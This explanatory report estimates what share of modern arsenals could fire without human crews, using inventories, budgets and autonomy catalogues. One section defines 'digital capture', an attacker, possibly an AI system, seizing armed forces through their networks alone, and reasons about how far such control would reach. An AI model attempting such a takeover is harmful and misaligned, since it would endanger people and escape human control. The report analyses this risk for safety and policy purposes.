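# How much of a modern arsenal can fire without human crews

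## The human steps between a stored weapon and a shot

Inventories of a state's arsenal usually separate the platform (the vehicle, ship or aircraft that carries a weapon) from the munition (the shell, missile, bomb or one-way drone that leaves it). Software has taken over part of the work on both. Some air defences can detect an incoming missile and shoot at it without further command, and pilots fly armed aircraft from another continent. But most weapons still need people beside them at some point to load, fuel, arm or repair them.

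The share of an arsenal that could fire without human crews matters to military planners for practical reasons. It also matters for AI safety, where one concern is that an attacker, human or machine, might gain control of a country's armed forces through their computers alone. The force available to that attacker would depend partly on how many weapons still need people to prepare or fire them by hand.

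The long debate about autonomous weapons concerns who picks the target, so it settles little about the other steps people carry out before a weapon fires. American policy rests on the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive that also covers armed platforms with a crew aboard or at a remote station. Its definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further operator input. The definition excludes the work people do before activation, which is considerable for most munitions.

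### From the depot to the target

A guided bomb for an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed U.S. Air Force drone, is stored as separate parts. Truck drivers, crane operators and dock workers move the parts from a depot to an air base, where ammunition troops take over. *HERE COMES THE BOOM* (Hunt, 2025) described such troops practising at a base in Alaska. One noncommissioned officer, one crew chief and several airmen first tested their hoist, forklift, trailer and conveyor. Some then checked the tail kits, the rear sections of the bombs, while others set the bomb bodies on rails. They fitted the tails one bomb at a time, tested the fuzes and put eight finished bombs on a trailer for the flightline, where the aircraft are parked.

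Other munitions need different handling, though not obviously less of it. *One missile, many hands* (Moehlman, 2026) shows two inspectors and a crew chief moving a single live missile onto a trailer at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. Their squadron assembles, inspects and documents each missile before it reaches an aircraft. *The life and death of WSEP missiles* (Del Oso) describes how the squadron takes these missiles, which are for test shots, apart and rebuilds them to transmit data in flight. A combat missile would skip that step, so the Florida accounts probably overstate the handwork a little. Airmen also check gun ammunition by hand. According to an Air National Guard account of an F-15 wing, they feel every 20 mm round for dents and burrs, and each jet carries 940 rounds.

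Loading weapons onto a Reaper takes a team of three. Blundon (2025) filmed three-person teams racing each other at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, and the Air National Guard's *MQ-9 maintainers, planners integrate during Freedom Flag 25-1* (2025) named the three specialists who put a Hellfire missile on a Reaper in South Korea. Heavier weapons need special equipment. Schellenberg (2026), in *7th Munitions Squadron sharpens their edge*, showed airmen using a loading frame to position a cruise missile for a B-1B bomber. Ground crew also fuel the aircraft, and someone arms the weapons, usually by pulling out safety pins shortly before take-off.

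For an aircraft, positioning means flying to the target area. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2020), a ground station at the forward airfield usually handles take-off and landing, while a crew in the United States runs the rest of the mission by satellite. The crew is a pilot and a sensor operator, plus a mission coordinator when needed. Newer equipment removes some of the forward staff. Munguia, in *SLR*, reported that crews can now start, taxi, launch and land a Reaper from a distant location. In a variant that Munguia (2023) photographed in training, maintenance airmen start the aircraft from a portable station and hand it to an automatic take-off system.

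The decision to strike takes shape before the weapon is released. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's report *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* divides targeting into four phases: setting goals, developing targets and choosing the means, executing the mission, and assessing the result. Commanders and analysts shape the decision in the first three. Software increasingly nominates and ranks targets, but people have still made the final decision in most reported cases. According to Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), human judgment was still central to targeting in the American campaign against Iran. Once the strike is authorized, the sensor operator aims, typically by holding a laser on the target, and the crew releases the bomb.

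After releasing its bomb, the Reaper has to return to base. One landed itself at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico while a crew only monitored it, according to an account on the military news service DVIDS. On the ground, maintainers inspect and repair the aircraft, and the loading team returns with its trailer. In an exercise covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine, a Reaper wing that flew 45 sorties in five days relied on maintainers, munitions specialists, schedulers, air traffic controllers and range staff as well as pilots.

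### Handwork and information

A physical step is work that people must do by hand on or near the weapon. Storage, transport, assembly, fuelling, loading, arming, repair and reloading are physical steps for nearly every munition in service. Authorisation, aiming and firing mostly involve information. A person reads something, decides and sends a command, which can travel by cable or satellite. Positioning and recovery vary by weapon. A Reaper drone can taxi and land on a remote command, whereas soldiers tow the M777 howitzer behind seven-ton trucks, according to *M777 Howitzer*.

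Firing a howitzer is also only a small part of its crew's work, so automating that step would be easy but would barely reduce the crew. Marines haul the 155 mm shells to each gun position (Lackey, 2017, *Loader lugs lead*). In a U.S. Marine Corps account of an exercise in Hawaii, the gunners check that a round has the correct propellant charge and load it, and one of them fires by pulling a cord. Barnes (2011), writing from a fire base in Afghanistan, noted that a radio operator could qualify to pull that cord, but that only trained artillerymen could handle the charges and ammunition.

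So far, militaries have used AI mainly for information tasks rather than physical ones. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) sorts military AI by task, including processing intelligence, nominating targets, steering weapons in the last stretch of flight, controlling swarms and planning logistics. Planning logistics does not include physically moving the supplies. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that software which assigns targets and directs weapons should itself count as an autonomous weapon. That proposal makes sense for a debate about who decides to kill, but it does not change the need for people to load the weapons.

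The manual work of preparing weapons depends on information, because crews follow an order, a schedule or a list. In a U.S. Air Force account, ammunition troops supporting B-1 bombers build and load a preselected mix of bombs, called the standard configuration load, without needing to know the target.

### Aboard, at the weapon, and the next day

Writers on military drones often run together three questions that have different answers.

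An uncrewed platform has nobody aboard, but it can still need a team on the ground. CSIS counts three to six people behind a single strike by a first-person-view drone, a small drone that a pilot steers through its onboard camera. The team consists of the pilot, an operator who watches sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to strike. Reapers need more people, even with a compact launch kit that MilitarySpot described as a dramatic saving because it cut the ground team from between 30 and 150 people to eight.

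Remotely operated and autonomous weapons both fire with nobody at the weapon, but they differ in who chooses the target. With a remotely operated weapon, a person elsewhere chooses the target and sends the command. With an autonomous one, software chooses. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, use common labels for the human role. A person "in the loop" has decided which specific targets the weapon should attack. A person "on the loop" watches the weapon choose and can stop it. With a person "out of the loop", nobody can intervene. They also warn that "autonomous" means nothing until one names the task. For example, a missile may steer itself towards a target that a pilot selected.

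Most drones today are remotely operated, and losing the link usually ends their usefulness. A Reaper that loses contact flies to a preset area and waits, according to Bentley (2022), in *361st Expeditionary Attack Squadron MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet*. Drones are becoming more autonomous, but sources disagree on whether any fielded drone can already attack without an operator. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the V2U, a Russian drone, as reportedly able to find, select and attack targets without one, while CSIS holds that Russia has come closest but that no one has fielded full autonomy. Rules can also require a human step that the hardware doesn't need. Just Security's example is the Altius, an American drone that can carry out a whole mission alone, but whose maker said in 2023 that operators still had to approve each attack. For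 counting weapons that can fire without crews, capability matters more than permission, because a change of policy requires no new hardware.

A weapon that fires without a crew still needs people to reload it once its ready rounds run out. A ready round is a munition already loaded in a working launcher, so nobody has to touch it before it fires. The Israeli Harpy, one of the oldest weapons with a fair claim to being autonomous, has been able to search for enemy radars and attack them unaided since the early 1990s. It is a loitering munition, a one-way drone that circles an area before diving on a target. Each Harpy can attack only once, and people have to load the next one into the launcher. Crewed jets also depend on ground teams to reload them. Task & Purpose's *How airmen perform the fine art of arming F-16 fighter jets* describes a drill called an integrated combat turn, in which a ground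 team recovers, reloads and relaunches two aircraft with as few people as possible. Air forces practice this because the work limits how often the jets can fight.

### Four groups of weapons

These distinctions give four groups, ordered by how much a weapon depends on people nearby.

- **Group 1:** weapons that, once loaded and switched on, can select a target and fire unattended.
- **Group 2:** weapons that, once loaded, will fire on a remote command with nobody at the weapon.
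- **Group 3:** weapons that people at the site must prepare by hand before each firing or flight.
- **Group 4:** weapons that need a crew aboard or at their controls throughout.

Some weapons fit more than one description, so this report classifies each weapon by the condition in which forces normally keep it, and counts people as "at their controls" only if they are physically there. A Reaper still needs its pilot in Nevada today, but the pilot's work consists of exchanging information with the aircraft, so it does not put the Reaper in Group 4.

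| Weapon | Anyone aboard? | Anyone at it when it fires? | Another shot the next day? | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towed howitzer | No (nothing to board) | Yes, the gun crew | Yes, while crew and shells last | 4 |
| Large armed drone | No | No | After a ground crew refuels and reloads it | 3 |
| Missile in a sealed canister | No | No | Only from another loaded canister | 2, or 1 with an automatic mode |
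| Small quadcopter bomb | No | No | Only with another drone, armed by hand | 3 |

The howitzer clearly needs a human crew, who load every shell and pull the cord that fires it. One soldier told the National Guard that it takes the whole crew working together to operate the gun.

A parked Reaper belongs in Group 3 because a ground crew must fuel and load it before it can be used. Once it is flying with missiles aboard, it behaves like a Group 2 weapon until it runs out of fuel or missiles. A count for a particular hour would therefore depend on how many Reapers were flying.

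The canister missile needs the least human handling. Its canister serves as both packaging and launch tube, so once a crew has mounted it on a working launcher, nobody needs to touch the missile before it fires. Whether it belongs in Group 1 or Group 2 depends on the software that controls it. SIPRI notes that the American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator orders each engagement, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Once people switch auto-fire on, the system detects and fires without a further command, so a launcher with such a mode counts in Group 1 even if its operators seldom use it.

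Small quadcopters go in Group 3, since somebody connects the battery and attaches the explosive before each flight. Doing this work in advance can move them to Group 2. For Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, people armed quadcopters ahead of time in a safer place than the launch site, then hid them in trucks. During the journey, the drones were in effect ready rounds.

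### One gun, three counts

An automatic gun on a warship is harder to classify. With its own radar and a full magazine, it can track and shoot down an incoming missile unattended, which puts it in Group 1. But it draws its power from the ship, which belongs in Group 4 because sailors run the engines, fight fires, repair the radar and refill the magazine.

Both answers are correct, but they are based on counting different things. Suppose a warship has one such gun, with 1,500 rounds in its magazine, and 90 missiles in launch cells, and that the missiles belong in Group 2. The Group 1 share is then zero out of one platform, one out of 91 launchers (about 1 percent) if each cell counts as a launcher, or 1,500 out of 1,590 munitions (about 94 percent). If the gun fires 75 rounds a second, it empties its magazine in 20 seconds, and someone then has to carry up more ammunition.

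Scharre and Horowitz would avoid the puzzle by treating the munition, launching platform, sensor and communication links as one weapon system. This approach suits a discussion of responsibility but does not yield a percentage. Any figure for the share of an arsenal that can fire without crews needs a stated unit and, preferably, the length of time for which it holds.

### Digital capture

Digital capture means gaining control of armed forces only through their computers and networks, with none of the attacker's own people or robots on site. The attacker could be of any kind, including a foreign state, a rogue insider or an AI system. The definition includes cases where soldiers obey forged orders in good faith, because those soldiers are not the attacker's people, but it excludes a coup by soldiers who knowingly side with the attacker.

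Scharre and Horowitz observed in 2015 that the operators of automatic defences usually sit on the same ship or base as the weapon, and so can override it through the hardware if the software fails or comes under cyber attack. The following argument instead concerns the physical work people must do before a weapon can fire.

An attacker who controls only the networks and has nobody on site can fire only the weapons that are already loaded, fuelled and in working order. For every later shot, somebody has to load, fuel, arm or repair something by hand. The attacker's usable force therefore shrinks with each shot and each breakdown, unless people on site keep doing this work.

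## Inventories: how much of today's forces is uncrewed

Most large weapons in public inventories have a crew aboard. Small drones have none, and factories now make so many that they make up most of any total that includes them. The uncrewed share of an arsenal can be below 1 percent or above 99 percent, depending on whether one counts platforms, munitions or money.

### Tanks, combat aircraft and warships

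SIPRI estimated that there were 12,187 nuclear warheads worldwide in January 2026. Counts of other weapons usually start with two yearly publications. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, publishes *The Military Balance*, and the aviation news company FlightGlobal publishes the directory *World Air Forces*. The directory's 2026 edition lists 52,231 aircraft in active use across 161 countries, a quarter of them American. That total includes tankers, transports and trainers, so it is a poor measure of firepower.

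The French think tank IFRI has narrower counts for 2025, which appeared in Defence24, a Polish defence news site. The IISS tank figures in the table deserve some caution because they come second-hand from a Russian news site's summary of the 2026 *Military Balance* (www1.ru, 2026).

| Type and source | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| All military aircraft (FlightGlobal) | 13,033 | 3,529 | 4,237 |
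| Combat aircraft (IFRI) | 3,068 | 2,220 | 1,052 |
| Large warships (IFRI) | 113 | 100 | 34 |
| Tanks (IFRI) | 4,140 | 4,700 | 5,630 |
| Tanks (IISS) | about 2,640 | about 4,700 | about 3,460 |

The two tank counts for Russia differ by more than 2,000, probably because only the higher one includes tanks in storage. According to www1.ru, IISS lists another 2,100 Russian tanks in depots, which would bring its total to 5,560, very close to IFRI's. The gap between the American counts may have the same cause. A stored tank needs mechanics, fuel and ammunition before it can fight, so the lower figures are more useful here.

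The sources agree more closely on combat aircraft. www1.ru's *US outpaces Russia in combat aircraft by almost 2.5 times* (2026) cites IISS figures of 2,444 for the United States, or nearly 3,000 with the National Guard, and about 1,200 for Russia.

Even so, some of these numbers are educated guesses. FlightGlobal raised its estimate of China's operational J-20 stealth fighters from 19 to 250 in a single edition, after several sources indicated factories had built around 300. It also warned that its figures for some Russian bombers are probably too high, because outsiders cannot verify how many Ukraine destroyed in Operation Spiderweb. The directory leaves out aircraft in storage or undergoing upgrades, so its totals are closer to the number of usable ones.

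### Large armed drones, uncrewed ships and ground robots

FlightGlobal's overview of its directory gives no number for drones, so the American share has to be estimated from an assumed count. If the United States operates between 300 and 500 large armed drones, mainly Reapers and the Army's similar Gray Eagles, adding them to IFRI's 3,068 combat aircraft would make them between 9 and 14 percent of the combined fleet.

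According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Unmanned Systems is America's Military Buying in 2026?*, the Army stopped buying Gray Eagle drones in 2025 and plans to retire the older ones by 2028. Officials argued that large drones and helicopters had survived poorly over Ukraine.

The uncrewed share at sea is close to zero. The *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026), from the Department of War (the Trump administration's second name for the Department of Defense), lists 287 "battle force ships" for 2026, which include submarines, supply ships, destroyers and carriers. The budget would pay for 18 more, all of crewed types. The department's companion *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes a request for $50 million to buy one medium uncrewed surface vessel. That vessel is not among the 18, so the official ship count evidently excludes such craft.

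A simple count of ground robots can mislead. Andreas Urbanski, a former Airbus and Google Cloud employee, argues that most military robots will scout, clear mines and carry supplies rather than fight, according to a summary by Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace. The U.S. Army's largest planned purchase of ground robots fits his description. The Army might order up to 2,195 wheeled carriers in 2027, according to Inside Unmanned Systems, which compared them to mules rather than tanks. If it ordered that many, robots would make up 45 percent of a combined total of tanks and carriers, though few if any would be armed.

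The United States has about 6,000 major crewed platforms, counting tanks in service, combat aircraft and battle force ships. It also has 300 to 500 armed drones, which makes the uncrewed share between 5 and 8 percent. Counting artillery, attack helicopters and infantry fighting vehicles would lower that share, since nearly all of them have crews.

China and Russia are harder to assess. The evidence on China is about what its factories could build. Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, about nine times as many as American ones, and China makes at least 90 percent of the permanent magnets in drone motors, according to Vision of Humanity. China could probably expand its drone fleet quickly, but these figures don't measure how many armed drones its forces already have. For Russia, reports of individual models such as the V2U are easier to find than totals.

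### Small drones swamp the count

Ukraine made nearly five million drones in 2025, according to Vision of Humanity. In July 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky put output at 10 million a year and set a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Zelensky has an interest in giving a large number, but purchasing records also show growth. Ukraine's defence ministry announced in October that drone deliveries to its procurement agency were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025, and that new contracts were 5.5 times as high.

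That announcement also shows how loosely people use these figures. The headline of *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) refers to production, but the ministry was describing its own orders and deliveries. The headline also calls growth to 3.7 times the old level a 370 percent jump, when it is a rise of 270 percent.

FlightGlobal lists 347 military aircraft for Ukraine. Put those beside five million drones and the uncrewed share is 99.99 percent.

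Comparing a year's drone production with a stock of aircraft is unfair, because fighter jets serve for decades and one-way drones fly only once. Even reusable small drones in Ukraine have lasted as few as 10 to 15 flights on average, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. If Ukrainian forces used up each drone within a month of production, then at five million drones a year they would have only about 400,000 at any moment. That would still be more than a thousand drones for every crewed aircraft, so the percentage would barely change.

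American figures could soon jump in the same way. In December 2025 the U.S. Army announced a $1 billion plan to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). Adding them to the 6,000 major platforms would raise the uncrewed share from between 5 and 8 percent to about 98 percent. The drones would cost roughly $2,900 each. An uncrewed fighter of the kind the Air Force is buying costs around $30 million, about as much as 10,000 of these drones, but it also counts as one item.

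Whether small drones count as platforms depends partly on how a military classifies them. In 2025 the Pentagon reclassified its smaller drones as expendable ammunition, which lets mid-ranking officers buy and use them more freely. This is sensible for drones that rarely come back, but it moves hundreds of thousands of items from the platform count to the ammunition count.

A single "system" can include several aircraft. The Army's 2026 request included 500 systems of a cheap reconfigurable drone for small units, each with six aircraft, a control station, a charger and batteries. That can be counted as 500 systems or 3,000 aircraft.

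### Counting by munitions

The share of munitions that are drones is a more useful measure than the share that are uncrewed, because no shell or missile has a crew. Governments seldom publish their stocks, so any estimate requires assumptions. If an army holds 340,000 small drones and 3 million artillery shells, for example, drones make up about 10 percent of its munitions. If it also counts 100 million rifle cartridges, the drone share falls to 0.3 percent.

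It seems reasonable to leave cartridges out of an estimate of military power, since soldiers have to fire most of them by hand. But most shells and small drones also need work by hand, so a munition count is informative only if it separates rounds that are ready to fire from those stored in depots.

Expensive munitions add little to such a count. The Pentagon's request for one-off money in 2027 includes 1,636 PAC-3 MSE interceptors, the missiles that Patriot batteries fire at aircraft and ballistic missiles. At about $4.3 million each, the order would cost $7 billion, seven times as much as the Army's plan for small drones, but it would add fewer items than that plan is meant to deliver in an average week.

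### Counting by money

Measuring the uncrewed share by spending gives large weapons more weight than small ones. For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the Department of War requested $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems in the air, on land and at sea. That is about 7 percent of its request for buying and developing equipment, which the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) puts at $413.1 billion for procurement and $343.7 billion for research and development. This comparison is fairer than one with the whole $1.45 trillion request, nearly half of which covers pay, fuel, maintenance, buildings and other running costs.

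This share is probably too high. The $54.0 billion includes $39.2 billion from the Drone Dominance initiative, and according to Oliverio's breakdown, only $16.9 billion of that would buy uncrewed systems. The rest would go to logistics in contested areas ($13.5 billion), software that lets machines work together ($4.5 billion), and institutional systems and staff ($4.3 billion). Without those three items, the share falls to about 4 percent.

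Press reports contain several similar totals, which readers could easily add up by mistake:

- **$53.6 billion** is the full Drone Dominance request. It consists of the $39.2 billion above and $14.4 billion for shooting down or jamming other countries' drones.
- **$54.0 billion** is the department's total for autonomous and remotely operated systems, with the defences against drones left out.
- **$54.6 billion** is the request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office that started with $225 million, according to Trimble, in *Debrief*. One office can hardly receive more than the department's total for all such systems, so the two figures must cover different things.
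- **$50 billion** is the rough sum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sought in October 2026 for autonomous and robotic systems.

Hegseth may have been restating much of the earlier budget request, so adding his figure to it could count the same money twice. Oliverio described the figure as separate from the request, but the Pentagon had already asked for all of the Drone Dominance money through the same kind of bill Hegseth was discussing.

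The share looks even smaller worldwide. Shephard's *The 2020s* puts annual drone spending at $2.9 billion in 2020 and forecasts $16.3 billion for 2028. Forces News reports that IISS estimated total defence spending at $2.63 trillion in 2025, and the 2028 forecast is 0.6 percent of that total. But the American request for 2027 alone is more than three times Shephard's 2028 forecast. The forecast may be lower because Shephard covers only aerial drones and perhaps defines spending on them more narrowly, or because it expects Congress to refuse much of the money.

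The American and Ukrainian figures, side by side, show how much depends on the unit:

| What is counted | Uncrewed | Comparison | Uncrewed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major U.S. platforms | 300–500 large armed drones (assumed) | about 6,000 crewed tanks, combat aircraft and ships | 5–8% |
| The same, plus the Army's planned small drones | about 340,000 | about 6,000 crewed platforms | about 98% |
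| Ukrainian aircraft, plus drones made in 2025 | nearly 5 million | 347 aircraft | 99.99% |
| Munitions of an imaginary army | 340,000 small drones | 3 million shells | about 10% |
| U.S. request for equipment and research, 2027 | $54.0 billion | $756.8 billion in all | about 7% |

### From a request to a delivered weapon

Congress has to appropriate the money in a budget request before the Pentagon can commit it to contracts (officials call this obligating it), and the Treasury pays most of the bill only after suppliers deliver. The uncrewed share of the 2027 budget could shrink at each step.

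The first step is already in doubt. The Pentagon asked for the Drone Dominance money as "mandatory" funding, a one-off sum outside the yearly defence bill. The money depends on Congress passing a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reported that by June 2026 the senators who write the yearly defence bill doubted that another reconciliation bill for defence would pass.

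Their own draft for 2027 provides much less money for drones. The summary in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* shows $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an extra $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. That is about 1.3 percent of the draft's $488.6 billion for procurement and research. The uncrewed share is probably somewhat higher, because purchases such as uncrewed fighters may come under other headings. The Group, which was to receive $54.6 billion, would get a small fraction of that unless Congress also passed a reconciliation bill.

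The senators moved nearly $69 billion for many kinds of weapons from the requested one-time funding into the regular budget, arguing that manufacturers invest more readily when they can expect orders every year. They did not object to drones as such.

Money that Congress has approved can also go unused. A 2025 reconciliation law gave the Pentagon about $153 billion for many purposes, including drones. Almost a year later, officials had obligated only half of it, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Payments would normally come later still, since the government pays for much equipment on delivery.

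Replicator, an earlier Pentagon programme, was supposed to field thousands of autonomous systems but had apparently fielded only hundreds by its target date, according to a November 2025 *Washington Times* review cited by DroneXL (2026). The exact number is classified. This shortfall gives reason to doubt the larger promises. Hegseth spoke in October 2026 of handling hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones within the year, whereas the Army had expected to receive only tens of thousands of small drones in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027.

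### Plans for 2032

The Army is moving toward more uncrewed systems, even if the dates slip. It asked for $726 million for small drones in 2026, up from $98 million the year before, according to Inside Unmanned Systems.

The number of larger uncrewed aircraft will grow more slowly but will affect a platform count more. The U.S. Air Force wants at least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters, in service by 2032 (DefenseScoop, *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032*, 2026). The first of these jets have begun to come off the production lines. The service also wants 500 cheaper drones by then to eventually replace the Reaper. If it gets all 1,000 and the crewed fleet stays the same size, uncrewed aircraft would make up about a quarter of American combat aircraft, up from the 9 to 14 percent estimated above.

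The budget for the uncrewed jets is still small for a goal of 500 by 2032. The Air Force requested $996.5 million in 2027 to start buying them. At $30 million each, that would pay for about 33 aircraft, though officials say the price is coming in lower. The service would then have to add more than 90 a year to reach 500, a fast pace for a new combat aircraft.

The Air Force also plans to buy nearly 28,000 low-cost cruise missiles over five years. A count of platforms would not include them, but they might add more firepower than the uncrewed jets do.

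### Crews behind the drones, missiles aboard the ships

Platform counts are a poor guide to how much an attacker could fire remotely, because they can both overstate and understate it. They make drones look too independent, since the new uncrewed jets will need a ground crew between flights, as the Reaper does, unless machines take over that work.

Purchases of launchers show the same dependence. The Army plans to buy 6,700 Coyotes, small interceptors that destroy drones, but only 304 launchers, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. That is about 22 interceptors per launcher, far more than each one holds, so most would stay in storage until soldiers loaded them.

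Platform counts also understate how many weapons a crewed ship can fire without anyone touching them. The 2027 request includes one Arleigh Burke-class destroyer, a warship with a crew of about 300. New ships of this class have 96 vertical launch cells, tubes that hold missiles in sealed canisters. A platform count lists the destroyer as one crewed ship and omits these cells, which belong in Group 2 whenever they are loaded.

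Together, six such destroyers have more launch cells than the Air Force plans to have uncrewed jets in 2032. The Navy does not publish how many of its cells hold a missile on a given day.

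## Weapons with automatic firing modes: catalogues and accident inquiries

An inventory can list a ship's gun without recording whether it can fire by itself. So researchers have had to build their own catalogues of weapons with an automatic mode, in which people switch the weapon on and software then detects targets and fires at them. They work mainly from manufacturers' brochures, press reports and government fact sheets. Their catalogues show fairly well which kinds of weapon belong in Group 1, but are a poor guide to how many such weapons exist.

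### SIPRI's 381 systems

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a one-year SIPRI study, is the baseline. It catalogued 381 military systems in service or under development in 12 arms-producing countries: the United States, China, Russia, Israel, India, Japan, South Korea and five European states. Of these, 175 carried weapons and 195 did not. The researchers could not determine whether the other 11 were armed. They sought three independent sources for each system, often struggled to find them, and graded their entries by reliability.

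The most common ability was steering. Of the 336 mobile systems, 277 could steer themselves in some way. Even simple functions counted, such as a robot following a soldier who wears a radio transmitter, or a drone flying between coordinates an operator has typed in. These functions save the operator work but have little to do with firing.

At least 154 systems had some autonomy in targeting, meaning that software helped to find, track, rank or attack targets. The study divides them by how far the software goes:

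| What the software does | Types |
|---|---|
| Finds or ranks targets, and a person decides whether to attack | 50 |
| Helps the operator, and may or may not be able to attack by itself | 31 |
| Can attack without a direct human command | 49 |
| Passes on target information from a system that is unarmed or probably so | 24 |

The 49 types in the third row are the candidates for Group 1. They make up 28 percent of the 175 armed systems, or 46 percent if all 31 unclear types are included. According to a footnote on the 49, open sources could not show whether the target-recognition software was connected to an automatic trigger. The footnote is probably misplaced, because it fits the 31 unclear types much better. If it does apply to the 49, that count is less certain than it appears.

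Most of the 49 types protect a ship, a base or a vehicle against incoming projectiles. Boulanin and Verbruggen counted 17 models of active protection system (a device that shoots down rockets and missiles aimed at a tank), three sentry guns and four loitering munitions. If all of these are among the 49, the remaining types, about 25, are presumably nearly all air defences.

Some of these weapons had been designed or tested but never deployed. Of the 17 active protection systems, seven were in use, three were still under development, six had never been sold, and one had been retired.

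### Types are not weapons

The 28 and 46 percent figures are shares of a sample, not of any country's arsenal. Boulanin and Verbruggen looked for autonomy and for uncrewed systems, so their sample leaves out ordinary howitzers, rifles and most tanks. This makes the automatic share much higher than it would be in a real army.

The dataset also counts each model once, no matter how many units exist. Suppose an army owns 1,000 towed howitzers of one model and 50 air-defence launchers of another, and only the launchers have an automatic mode. Half of its models can fire unattended, but they make up less than 5 percent of its weapons.

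Boulanin and Verbruggen left guided munitions out of their catalogue because covering them would have required a separate study. They refer readers to a 2016 survey by Heather Roff at Arizona State University that covers many of them. Most guided munitions home in on a target or location that a person has already chosen, so the omission matters less than it might seem. One exception is the Dual-Mode Brimstone, a British missile that can search an assigned area for armoured vehicles and reportedly rejects buses and cars. Norway's Naval Strike Missile compares infrared images of ships with a stored library. Both missiles take over part of the choice of target, but only after somebody has launched them, and they need as much loading and maintenance as simpler missiles.

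The study found that at least 89 countries, nearly half of the world's states, had air defences with an automatic or semi-automatic mode, and 63 of them had more than one type. Ten countries had active protection systems, and about four had sentry guns. A later estimate of where Group 1 weapons are should therefore start with air defence.

### Later catalogues

*Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022), by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, uses a smaller sample of ten systems, chosen to show the range of what companies were developing. It reports more producers in more countries, and weapons for a wider variety of surroundings. It describes older automatic weapons as mostly defending a fixed spot, with an operator close by and a narrow set of permitted targets, while newer ones can cover more ground. The ten systems can illustrate this change but are too few and too selectively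 chosen to measure it.

*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) examines one class of weapon in more depth, cataloguing 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states have bought. Three are mainly for attacking radars, eight for armoured vehicles and 13 for people and light vehicles. Manufacturers advertise most of the 24 as weapons whose operator must authorise each strike and can call it off, which would put them outside Group 1. Only two, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2, came with any reference to AI.

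Company claims are weak evidence of how autonomous a weapon is. Bode and Watts note that a company may exaggerate its product's autonomy to buyers and play it down before the United Nations. They also stress that a weapon may contain automatic functions that its owners never use. This report counts any automatic function a weapon actually has, whether or not it is used.

*Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) reports that Taiwan planned to have 104 Chien Hsiangs by 2025, a rare figure for actual weapons. The Chien Hsiang is a radar-hunting munition that closely resembles the Israeli Harpy, and analysts think it could attack without direct supervision. One trailer holds up to 12 in launch canisters, so nine trailers could keep the whole planned stock loaded. With figures like these for every model, researchers could calculate what share of ready rounds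 can attack without direct supervision.

Catalogues can differ even on basic specifications. Watts and Bode, citing the manufacturer, say the Harpy can fly for nine hours. Boulanin and Verbruggen say the original Harpy can fly for two hours and a newer version, the Harpy NG, for nine. The manufacturer's page probably describes the newer version.

More recent work has widened the lists. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Simmons-Edler and colleagues listed many autonomous weapons for air, land and sea in 2024, along with autonomous command systems. But there is still no universally accepted test for calling a weapon fully autonomous (*Meaningful Human Command*, 2026), so two careful researchers could classify the same weapon differently. SIPRI (2026) now includes autonomous weapon systems among the technologies that armed forces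 use routinely in conflicts, though routine use does not require a large stock.

### How a close-in gun fires by itself

Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War, before the computer chip was invented. Radars and computers have improved greatly since then, but the principle is the same.

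The Phalanx, an American gun that defends a ship against missiles in their last seconds of flight, is a simple example. Sailors load it, a commander decides when to switch it on, and people set the limits within which it may fire, including minimum and maximum target speeds.

From then on the engagement runs in four steps, as Boulanin and Verbruggen describe it:

1. **Detection.** The radar sends out radio signals and picks up their reflections from objects nearby.
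2. **Classification.** Software checks whether an object is coming closer, whether its predicted path would hit the ship, and whether its speed falls between the two limits. It disregards anything that fails a test.
3. **Ranking.** If several objects pass, a close-in gun generally takes the one that poses the most immediate threat.
4. **Firing.** In automatic mode, the gun shoots without a further command. An operator can watch and stop it.

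None of the tests in the second step checks who owns the object. Larger air defences often carry an "identification, friend or foe" (IFF) system, but close-in guns seldom do. A friendly aircraft flying straight at the ship at a speed within the set limits could therefore pass all three tests. The main protection against such a mistake is the crew's choice of when to switch on the automatic mode.

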